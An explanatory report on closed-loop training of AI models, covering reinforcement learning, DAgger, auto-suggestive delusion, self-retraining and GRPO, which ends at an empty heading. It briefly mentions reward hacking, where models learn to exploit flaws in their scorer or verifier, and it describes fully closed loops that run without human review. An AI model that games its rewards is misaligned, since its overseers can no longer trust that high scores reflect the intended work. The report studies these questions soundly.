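# Closed-loop training of AI systems: learning from their own outputs and environments, and what it does to capability and control

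## What open-loop and closed-loop training are

In closed-loop training, an AI model's own outputs, or their effects, help determine what the model learns from next. In open-loop training, the data stay the same whatever the model does. A language model that learns to predict the next word across a fixed collection of text is training open-loop. If the same model practises mathematics problems and learns from which of its answers were right, it is training closed-loop. Developers of current language models use both, usually starting with open-loop training.

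The terms come from control engineering. A boiler on a timer that runs for an hour every morning, however warm the house is, is under open-loop control. A thermostat makes the control closed-loop, because it switches the boiler according to the room's temperature, which depends partly on how much the boiler has already run. Karl Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook says that systems form a closed loop if they are connected in a cycle, and an open loop if that connection is broken.

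An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, though, because its rule (heat below 70°F, stop above) never changes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, describes a thermostat that has to discover the rule. It observes the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly, but over many episodes it settles on a sensible rule. This thermostat is in two loops. In one, the room's temperature changes what the heater does, and in the other, the rewards change the rule for running the heater. Closed-loop training refers only to a loop that changes the rule.

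The thermostat's rule is its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. Training changes the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final answer or action. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. *On-policy data* are rollouts by the current version of the model. Lambert explains that reinforcement-learning researchers use this term strictly, while people who work with preference data also count text from a version of the model saved before the current stage of training began.

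### The two objectives

Write θ for the weights and p(x; θ) for the probability that a model with those weights gives to a text x. Training on a fixed dataset D then means:

minimise L(θ) = E[−log p(x; θ)], with x drawn from D

E stands for the average. The quantity −log p(x; θ) is large when the model gave the text a low probability, so training pushes up the probability of whatever D contains. Reinforcement learning, the standard method for learning from reward, has a different aim:

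maximise J(θ) = E[R(x)], with x drawn from p(·; θ)

Here R(x) is the reward for rollout x. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) sets out the two objectives in almost this form. They differ in where θ appears. In L, θ is inside the brackets, so changing the weights changes the model's score on fixed data. In J, the reward does not contain θ, and the weights determine only which texts the model produces. The model can therefore raise its average reward only by producing different text, which becomes the data for the next training step.

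The calculus makes the same point. J(θ) is the sum, over every possible x, of p(x; θ)R(x). The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇J(θ) = E[R(x) ∇log p(x; θ)], with x drawn from p(·; θ)

and each training step makes a sampled text more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. Suppose a model answers 7 × 8 correctly a fifth of the time. Of a hundred rollouts about twenty are right, and the update favours those. Once the probability reaches a half, the next hundred contain about fifty right answers: the data have changed because the model has. A model that gets the answer once in a million tries will almost certainly produce a hundred wrong rollouts, and then there is nothing for the reward to strengthen. A fixed dataset with the right answer in it would have taught both models.

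*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats training on fixed examples as a special case of this kind of reward-driven update, in which the samples come from a dataset and each gets a score of 1. An algorithm's name is therefore a poor guide to whether the loop is closed. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simplified a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm. They gave a reward of 1 to answers that were both correct and short enough, and 0 to the rest. Removing the algorithm's other adjustments left ordinary supervised training on the model's own answers that had earned a 1. The training was closed-loop because the model generated those answers, even though the loss formula was the one used in open-loop training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way cut its average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy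 went from 59.0% to 59.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model shortened its answers by about 70% and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues credit the gains mainly to the on-policy data.

A model can also change its data without generating any of it, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, a navigation app that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it, and this affects the next day's traffic records. *Performative Prediction* (2023) contrasts this with standard supervised learning, where the distribution of the data is fixed and external to the problem. The theory replaces the fixed distribution D with a map D(θ), which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as the data distribution after a model is deployed with parameters θ. Weights that were best for the old distribution are probably no longer best for the new one, so the developer retrains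 the model, and the distribution shifts again. A convenient general test is that the loop is closed if θ appears in the description of where the data come from.

Whether training is open-loop or closed-loop depends on the time span considered. A web crawl from last year is fixed for the model now training on it, but next year's crawl will include text that this model wrote.

### The four parts of a loop

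For any training loop, we can ask what produces the data, what scores it, what the result changes, and who checks the change before it takes effect.

The producer may be people, the model, another model, or users reacting to the model. The scorer may be a *verifier*, a procedure that checks an output against something outside the model, such as a proof checker or a hidden test suite. It may also be a model trained to predict human preferences, or the model being trained. Some loops have no scorer. The scorer's quality matters a lot because a model can learn to get high reward without doing what the designers wanted (reward hacking).

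A closed loop can write back to the model's context, its weights, the code around it, or the process that trains it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) orders such changes by how long they last. A revised answer is gone when the episode ends. A weight update made during use may last for the session, and one made in a training phase persists. Changes to the surrounding code, which includes stored instructions, tools and memory, accumulate indefinitely. Rewriting that code is not strictly training, since the weights stay frozen, but the changes outlast the task, as trained weights do, and raise many of the same problems.

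### Feedback into context and feedback into weights

A frozen model can respond to feedback. When a programmer pastes an error message into a chat, the model's next attempt takes account of it, but the model itself is unchanged when the conversation ends, and so is its skill at using feedback. That skill varies between models. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studied models revising text under constraints that a program could check, with feedback that was always correct and complete. Even when they started from identical drafts, models differed a good deal in how they responded, and the differences did not follow model size. Seeing an error did not guarantee that a model would act on it effectively, and acting on it effectively did not guarantee that it would finish the job.

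*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) reports an experiment that separated the effects of context from those of weight updates in models that keep learning while in use. The paper calls taking text into context "reading" and keeping the resulting weight update "writing". Each model began with about 8,000 tokens of a real book and then generated 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens, with one training step per chunk. In the closed loop, the model kept the updates. In the control, it read its own chunks but discarded the updates. The experiment measured how well each version predicted later, human-written passages of the same book.

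Keeping the updates made prediction worse than in the control by 3.01, 6.00 and 0.40 nats in models with roughly 125M, 760M and 3B parameters, respectively. (A nat is a unit of log-probability; a loss of three nats means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, about a twentieth of the probability it otherwise would.) In a second experiment, a frozen copy of the original model generated all the text, and a separate copy learned from it. The learner still trained on machine-written text after every chunk, but its updates could not affect the text it saw next. This removed over 98% of the damage at 125M and 760M, the two sizes tested. At those sizes, nearly all the damage therefore depended on the model's updates changing the text it later trained on, not just on the text being machine-written.

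A further comparison ran a saved stream of degraded text through the 125M model twice from the same starting state. Prediction worsened by 1.61 nats when the model only read the text, and by 3.87 nats when it also updated its weights. Bad context therefore harms prediction while it is present, and updating on it stored a further 2.26 nats of harm in the weights.

People disagree about whether feedback into context makes a system closed-loop. In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a short post proposing a moratorium on some such systems, Gordon Worley (2024) calls a system closed-loop if its outputs return to it as inputs. By that definition, a chatbot with frozen weights can qualify, because its earlier answers sit in the context that shapes its later ones. Jordan Reynolds objected in the comments that an evaluation of the output against some objective must also return to the input. On this view,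 a language model that only rereads its own text is autoregressive (each word depends on the words before it) but not closed-loop.

Reynolds's definition is closer to the one engineers use. A thermostat acts on the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, so without a desired temperature it would have nothing to correct. But this stricter definition would exclude the loop that Luo and colleagues built, or include it only on a technicality. Their models learned to predict their own text, and nothing judged the text's quality. The loop still did damage, so a definition meant for training should cover it.

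In the rest of this report, closed-loop training requires that the model's outputs or their effects help determine the data or scores it learns from next. Like Worley's definition, this one doesn't require evaluation, but it is narrower about where the feedback must go. If feedback reaches only the context of a frozen model, the loop is closed during use, but the training is still open-loop.

### Who checks the change

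The fourth part of the loop, the check, has a scale of its own. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what each system improves: its behaviour in deployment (393 papers), its policy through training (340), the evaluator that defines "better" (318), or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. They then distinguished three degrees of loop closure:

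- **Human in the loop:** a person reviews each change.
- **Human on the loop:** the signal for improvement is automatic, but people audit the results and decide on release.
- **Fully closed:** the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

Nearly all the papers fall in the middle group, but this offers limited reassurance, partly because researchers who publish an experiment have usually looked at its results. Chen and colleagues also warn that their collection is a sample, and that outsiders see only what the leading laboratories choose to publish, which hides the most advanced loops first. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) criticizes the labels themselves. It notes that "in the loop" was an engineering term for a person who could halt the system, and argues that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people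 further away from it. Readers can learn from the label that somebody is supposed to audit, but not whether that person could spot a problem in time.

The survey describes a fully closed example, A-Evolve-Training. People set the objective and the range of options, and an automated system then ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses "closing the loop" for a further stage, which its timeline places in the future, when AI agents could build and train models themselves.

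"Closed" thus has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Closed-loop training refers to where the data come from, while full closure means that there is no human review. For example, training is closed-loop but not fully closed when a model learns only from its own rollouts and engineers inspect every checkpoint.

### Where the common training methods fall

| Method | Source of the tasks | Source of the outputs it learns from | Score | Loop |
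|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Fixed text collection | Mostly people | Prediction error only | Open |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed set of prompts | People or other models | Prediction error only | Open, unless the model writes its own examples |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | Fixed set of prompts | The model | A learned model of people's choices | Closed |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiers | Usually a fixed set of problems | The model | A checker | Closed |
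| Self-play | The model, as task-setter or opponent | The model | A game result, a checker or the model's own judgement | Closed |

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, trains a model to predict the next token over huge amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but trains on example prompts with good responses. It is open-loop as long as the responses come from somewhere other than the model. In the R1 recipe that Lambert describes, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled answers from a version of the model already trained by reinforcement learning, filtered them, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples built from them. This supervised stage was closed-loop because its training data came from the model's own outputs.

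Learning from human preferences bases a model's scores on people's judgements. For InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT inherited, OpenAI fitted a reward model to people's choices between competing answers to 33,000 prompts. It then trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers. The reward model was trained on outputs from an earlier version of the language model, and every update moves the current version away from that earlier one. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from its starting point. This counts as human on the loop because people judge answers but do not review each change to the weights. Learning from human preferences can also be open-loop, since some methods skip the reward model and train directly on a fixed set of compared answers.

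When a verifier replaces the reward model, scoring requires no human opinion, though people still choose the problems and decide what to release. In both methods, the model usually controls its responses but not its prompts, which come from a fixed list and don't depend on its earlier answers. In tasks with many steps, θ affects the situations as well as the responses, because actions such as editing a file or clicking a link change what the model sees next. Self-play gives the model the most influence over its data, because it supplies its own opponent or tasks, and the curriculum changes as it improves.

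## Why a model that predicts well can act badly until it learns from its own actions

A model that has learned to predict an expert's actions can also act in the expert's place. The model predicts what the expert would do next, we carry out that action, and the model receives the result before predicting again. This can turn a model that predicts a grandmaster's moves into a chess player, or one that predicts helpful replies into an assistant, without anyone having to define a reward.

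Open-loop training shows a model only histories that others produced, but a model that acts has to continue histories that it partly wrote itself. This causes three problems. Small mistakes lead to situations that the training data never covered. The model treats its own guesses as evidence about things it can't observe. It also avoids good plans because it predicts their results as if someone less capable will carry them out. Better prediction reduces the small mistakes, but even a perfect predictor would have the other two problems. Training the model on its own actions, with feedback, can help with all three.

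### Compounding error

Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The recordings show a car in the middle of the road, so the model learns what to do there. If the car drifts towards the verge, it is somewhere the driver never went, and the model's next action is likely to be worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can build up. If a task lasts T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the model departs from the expert's action with probability e in the situations the expert meets, the model's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by up to eT².

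The square comes from mistakes that the model never recovers from. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1), and a model that is lost from then on loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is therefore

eT + e(1 − e)(T − 1) + … + e(1 − e)^(T−1)

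With e = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to about 37 steps. If each mistake cost one step and had no after-effects, the model would lose only one. Over 50 steps the loss is about 11, so doubling the length of the task more than triples the loss. (The bound eT² is 100 here, which allows for failure at every single step. It is a guide to how fast the loss can grow, not to its size.)

The obvious remedy is to collect data in the situations that the model gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

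1. The expert does the task. Record each situation with the expert's action, and train a policy on these pairs.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Go back to step 2. After enough rounds, keep the policy that did best in validation.

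This is closed-loop training with an ordinary supervised loss. The policy determines which situations enter the dataset, and the expert labels each one with the action it would take. In a common variant, the expert also acts in place of the policy some of the time in early rounds, because a bad policy can spend a whole episode stuck in a situation that a better one would never reach.

For DAgger the excess cost is at most about uTe, plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action loses one step and the expert can then continue as normal, u is 1, and our example loses about one step instead of 37. If recovery takes five steps, the example loses about five. If the wrong action sends the car off a cliff, the expert can't recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is eT² again.

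In the DAgger bound, e is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve across all the situations the successive policies got into. These situations are more varied than the expert's, so an error rate of 1% is probably harder to achieve on them than on the original recordings.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovery. After 5 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of data, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. In a version of Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of what to do right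 next to one. Policies that were also trained on situations they had gotten into themselves learned to get unstuck.

### When does compounding error matter?

Rajaraman and colleagues later proved that no algorithm can always avoid the quadratic growth. With S states and N episodes of experience, there is always some case where the learner's expected loss is at least on the order of ST²/N, even if it can ask the expert for the right action in every state it visits. Some states never come up in those N episodes, and in the worst case the learner can't recover from a wrong guess there. So DAgger's advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable, as the u in its bound already implied.

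Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, came at the problem from the other side, and found that plain imitation is often better than its reputation. They analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss familiar from pretraining, −log p. After n demonstrations, the shortfall in reward is at most on the order of

R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward in an episode and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses among. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, longer tasks are no harder to imitate. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, not T².

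The calculation that gave 37 lost steps held the error rate per step at 1%, so a longer task offered more chances to go wrong. (Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%.) Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the episode. Until their first disagreement, the imitator and a deterministic expert are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. How small it gets depends on the number of demonstrations and needn't depend on their length.

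This result requires that the learner can represent the expert exactly, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers, the networks behind current language models, do. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², although consulting the expert online doesn't generally help in that case either. If the best available policy still makes some errors per step, a factor of T can come back.

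Their experiments are consistent with this. Models trained to imitate a simulated walker and an Atari player, each with the same architecture as its expert, did about as well on long episodes as on short ones. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, the imitator did worse on longer sequences because they required a more complex expert.

For language-model agents, exact representation seems to be the weak point, because people usually imitate a large model to train a smaller one. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared the trajectories of such agents with their experts' and found that they drifted further apart as the task went on. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of DAgger to software engineering, using a teacher with 30 billion parameters to train students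 with 4 and 8 billion. Each turn used either the student's action or the teacher's, chosen at random, and the teacher's share shrank as training progressed. The teacher also supplied the right answer at every turn, even when the student's action was used.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the small student trained with DAgger fixed 27.3% and the larger one 29.8%. The next-best method, which reached 23.4% and 26.2%, was also closed-loop, since the student acted and the teacher's probabilities were used to score each token it wrote. Imitating the teacher's recordings did worse than both of these methods. So did reinforcement learning, though it used only 293 training tasks, against 2,338 for DAgger.

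In robotics, some of what people attribute to compounding error may have another cause. Many robots predict a short sequence of movements and carry out several before looking again. This improves their success rate, supposedly because fewer decisions mean fewer chances for errors to build up. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on a furniture-assembly task. Reducing compounding errors with a variant of DAgger had much less effect on how long the robot should go without looking than using a demonstrator whose actions depended only on the current scene. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done and what they meant to do next, and a robot that sees only the last frame or two can't recover this information. When the robots had a long enough memory, looking at every step worked best.

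### Auto-suggestive delusion

Hidden information of this kind can make an expert hard to imitate, and it can also make a model misread its own actions. In the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe the mechanism, which they call auto-suggestive delusion.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a stock trader who can tell, through intuition or private data, whether a share is about to rise or fall. Rises and falls are equally likely. He buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so he always makes a profit. A model learns from records of his trades and profits, but the records leave out what he knew.

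As a predictor, the model does as well as anyone could. Before a trade it gives buying and selling half the probability each. Once it sees the trader buy, it predicts a profit with certainty, and it's right. By Bayes' rule:

P(rise | buy) = P(buy | rise) × P(rise) / P(buy) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1

When the model itself trades, it picks buy or sell at random, since that is its best prediction of the trader, and then treats its own choice as part of the record. If it buys, it again predicts a profit with certainty, because every purchase in its training records was followed by a profit. But its actual chance of a profit is one half.

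The calculation above *conditions* on the purchase: of all the occasions when the trader bought, on how many was the share about to rise? For the model's own trades, we need to know what happens if something unconnected with the share price settles the choice. This is an *intervention*, written do(buy). A coin toss can't affect whether the share was already about to rise, so

P(rise | do(buy)) = P(rise) = ½

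and the chance of a profit is also ½. Ortega and colleagues draw the general rule that an agent should condition on what it observes but treat its own past actions as interventions. It can then learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

If the model acts repeatedly, the delusion reinforces itself. Ortega and colleagues set up a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert knows which machine is best but picks it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert starts by considering each machine equally likely to be best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and loses. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the model also treats its own choice as evidence, it multiplies those odds by six, because the expert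 is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it is the best. The odds therefore double, and the model's probability that machine 3 is best rises from 1/5 to 1/3 even though it lost. If the model instead treated its choice as an intervention and updated only on the loss, the probability would fall to 1/13.

In the sample games that Ortega and colleagues print, machine 1 was the best. Two of the three runs that conditioned on past choices settled on a wrong machine, and one of these played machine 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won five times. All three runs that treated past choices as interventions ended up mostly playing machine 1.

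Language models can have the same problem because they receive their own words in the same form as other people's. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that is unsure who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". In human text, a confident attribution usually means that the writer knew, so the model then predicts text as if Maxwell were the author. It is unclear how often this causes real models' false statements. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the visible text reveals most of the hidden information, and more when the text is ambiguous.

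More recordings of experts won't help, because the recordings are already accurate. Training the model on its own output alone won't help either. Ortega and colleagues point out that putting a model's text back into its training corpus only confirms the delusion. The feedback has to include information that the model didn't generate.

The corrections can come from an expert who can see the hidden state. The model acts, the expert reveals what the right action would have been, and training moves the model's prediction towards that answer. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. The procedure resembles DAgger, which makes up for imperfect prediction and so becomes less useful as the imitator improves. But when information is hidden from the model, it needs the expert's corrections no matter how well it predicts.

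Douglas and colleagues show that real outcomes can correct the model's false confidence without an expert. If the model trades and is then retrained on records of what happened, half of the purchases in those records end in a loss, so it learns that buying leads to a profit half the time. This requires that the hidden state is independent of the model's choice and that the model sees the true result. Retraining doesn't make the model a good trader, because it still doesn't know which way the share will go.

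In their experiment with a small transformer and a simulated padlock, the model's predictions also improved much more than its actions. The lock had 15 switches. Ten had to be in the same positions every time, while the correct positions for the other five changed from game to game. The model learned from experts who always knew the full code, so it came to expect the lock to open as soon as it had tried the last switches. Fine-tuning on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, cut the gap between its predictions and the true chances by a factor of about eight, from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. Its success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Expert data still mattered a great deal, since a model trained from scratch on random attempts succeeded 0.05% of the time.

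### Predictor–policy incoherence

Even when nothing about the world is hidden, a model can be wrong about who will make the next move. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor–policy incoherence and demonstrate it with a card game in which a player chooses ♦ or ♥ three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with ♥ wins half the time, and everything else loses, so the best strategy is to play ♦ every time.

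Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. They win half their games after starting with ♥, but only a quarter after starting with ♦, because they then need to choose ♦ twice more. To make the model play well, we have it predict the moves of a player who went on to win. Winners started with ♥ twice as often as with ♦, so the model plays ♦ first only a third of the time.

The model is right about the players it learned from. But if the model started with ♦, it would always play two more diamonds, because every winner who started with ♦ did so. Its own chance of winning after ♦ is therefore 1, yet it chooses its first card as if a random player would finish the game. A larger model or more games of the same kind would lead to the same result.

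The repair is to let the model play, keep the games that it won, train on those, and repeat. Douglas and colleagues write this as an operator G, which turns a policy π into a new one:

G(π)(a | s) = P(a | s, success), when π chooses all the actions

So the new probability of an action is the share that it has among the successful games of the *current* policy. By Bayes' rule this multiplies the old probability by the action's success rate and rescales. For the first card, this gives

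new odds of ♦ = old odds × (success rate after ♦ ÷ success rate after ♥)

| Rounds of retraining | Chance of ♦ first | Odds, ♦ to ♥ | Success rate after ♦ | Success rate after ♥ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 1 : 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 : 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 : 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2 : 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 4 : 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 9/10 |

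The first round makes the policy's choice of opening card worse. Random players win half as often after ♦ as after ♥, so the odds of ♦ halve. The expected reward still rises, from 3/8 to 2/3, because the policy now always plays the correct second and third cards after ♦. From then on, it wins every game it starts with ♦ and half of those it starts with ♥, so the odds of ♦ double every round. After ten rounds in total, they are 256 to 1.

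Douglas and colleagues prove that this works in general: repeated application of G converges to an optimal policy. Their proof starts from the last action. After k rounds, the probability of an action there is proportional to

(original probability) × (success rate)^k

so the best action gains on the others by a constant factor each round, and in the end takes all the probability. Once the last action has settled, the success rates that follow the second-to-last have settled as well, and the same argument applies one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

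The proof assumes a task with a fixed length and starting point and finitely many states and actions. Success is all or nothing, and depends only on the final state and action. The original policy must give every action some probability in every state, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by a success rate. Each round of retraining must also be exact, as if the model had played infinitely many games and perfectly fitted the ones it won.

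Exactness is hard to achieve in practice. In the same game with eleven cards instead of three, random players who start with ♦ win only 1 game in 1,024. Even with infinite data, the first round of retraining cuts the odds of starting with ♦ to 1 in 512, and it takes nine more rounds to get back to even. In a sample of 1,000 random games, the chance that nobody plays eleven diamonds is about 61%. A model fitted exactly to the winners would then never start with ♦ again, and no amount of further retraining would change that.

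Douglas and colleagues tested this experimentally with a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that reads a desired result and the moves so far, then predicts the next move. They trained it on every possible game of noughts and crosses. They then set the desired result to a win, had the model play 10,000 games against a random opponent, fine-tuned it on those games, and repeated the process once. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round of fine-tuning and 0.83 after the second. Its average score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first round and stayed there after the second, even though it never moved second in the fine-tuning games.

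That supports the claim that retraining helps, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence as the gap between how the model plays when asked to win and how it plays otherwise. When the model moved first, this gap fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts a decline only in the limit, so two rounds of retraining neither refute nor confirm it. The model had under three million parameters, and they leave full-scale language models to future work.

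### From imitator to optimiser

A policy can be coherent without being optimal. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) defines a policy as coherent if its choices fit its own later behaviour, however strongly or weakly it favours the better option. In the three-card game, a player who plays perfectly after the first card, and picks that card in proportion to its real chance of winning, would play ♦ first two times out of three. This player has no false beliefs about what it will do next, but it still chooses the worse card a third of the time.

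In the table, the success rates are correct after one round of retraining and don't change after that. Each later round applies the same rates again, which shifts more probability onto ♦. Karwowski and Douglas show that in deterministic environments, further retraining is equivalent to lowering a temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a policy favours its best-scoring option.

The step that stops the model from underrating its own later moves also turns it from an imitator of other agents into an optimiser of an outcome. In the formula for the last action, the original probability, which reflects the habits of the people or programs the model learned from, appears once, while the success rate appears k times. After a few rounds, the model acts something like a competent version of the players in the data. In the limit, those players affect only how the policy divides its choices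 among equally good actions, and the definition of success determines the rest of its behaviour.

In the noughts-and-crosses experiment, when nobody asked the model to win, its score moving first rose from 0.57 before fine-tuning to 0.77 after two rounds. Training on games played to win seems to have made the model more likely to play to win by default.

Not all feedback pushes a model towards an outcome. In DAgger, the model's actions determine which situations it learns from, but the expert still supplies the right answers, so at best the model becomes a faithful imitator that can recover from its own mistakes. Retraining the stock trader's imitator on all its trades, including the losses, corrects its predictions without favouring any action. Training only on the successes does push the model towards an outcome, as does weighting rollouts by reward, which policy-gradient methods do in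 smaller steps.

A developer who wants a capable agent will want that push. Douglas and colleagues also consider deliberately leaving the flaws in place, because a model that is wrong about the effects of its own actions is less able to carry out a complicated plan. This idea is related to proposals for keeping AI purely predictive. One intermediate option is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which keeps the temperature above zero, so the model's original habits still influence its behavior along with the reward.

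## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Training a model on its own successes requires a way to tell them from its failures. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can often do this by comparing a final answer with the known one, running the code or checking the proof. Researchers call training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and it has become a standard way to train pretrained language models to solve hard mathematical problems.

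### One training step

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program works out each answer's *advantage*, which is how much better it did than expected.
4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

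The updated model then generates the answers for the next step. If the verifier has a flaw, training also makes the model more likely to produce answers that exploit it.

The update builds on the formula ∇J(θ) = E[R(x) ∇log p(x; θ)]. With rewards of 0 and 1, that formula strengthens right answers and ignores wrong ones. We can subtract any constant b from the reward without changing the average, because probabilities always add up to 1:

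E[∇log p(x; θ)] = Σ p(x; θ) ∇log p(x; θ) = Σ ∇p(x; θ) = ∇1 = 0

The gradient is therefore also

∇J(θ) = E[(R(x) − b) ∇log p(x; θ)]

and R(x) − b is the advantage if b is the reward we expected. Subtracting b makes the estimate less noisy. If the model gets a question right every time, for instance, there is nothing to learn from it, and with b = 1 the update is zero.

Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from DeepSeek, uses the other answers to the same question instead. For a group of answers with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

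Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
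|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When one answer in eight is right, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 66% of what they would be if four were right. Without the division, they would add up to 44%.

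Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake halfway through and still arrives at the right result, the update strengthens the mistake too. This should average out over many answers, as long as the mistake usually leads to a wrong result.

In practice the answers are often slightly out of date. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, DeepSeek's model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and the training program split them into 16 batches and updated the weights after each batch. By the last one, the answers came from a policy 15 updates old. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by ρ, the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. It also limits how far one set of answers can move the policy:

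min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Once a right answer is 1 + ε times as likely as when the model wrote it, making it more likely does not increase the objective further.

### Expert iteration and STaR

Simpler methods sample and check in the same way but don't compute advantages. *Expert iteration*, which repaired the card player's opening move, keeps the successes, fine-tunes on them, and repeats. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, which applied this idea to written reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the method as generating rationales and fine-tuning the model on the successful ones.

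In the group of eight, expert iteration gives the two right answers a weight of 1 and the six wrong ones a weight of 0, while GRPO gives them +1.73 and −0.58. For any one question, the two updates point in about the same direction on average, because subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average gradient. They differ in practice mainly because expert iteration usually trains longer on each batch of answers before collecting new ones, so its data are less strictly on-policy.

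### The generation–verification gap

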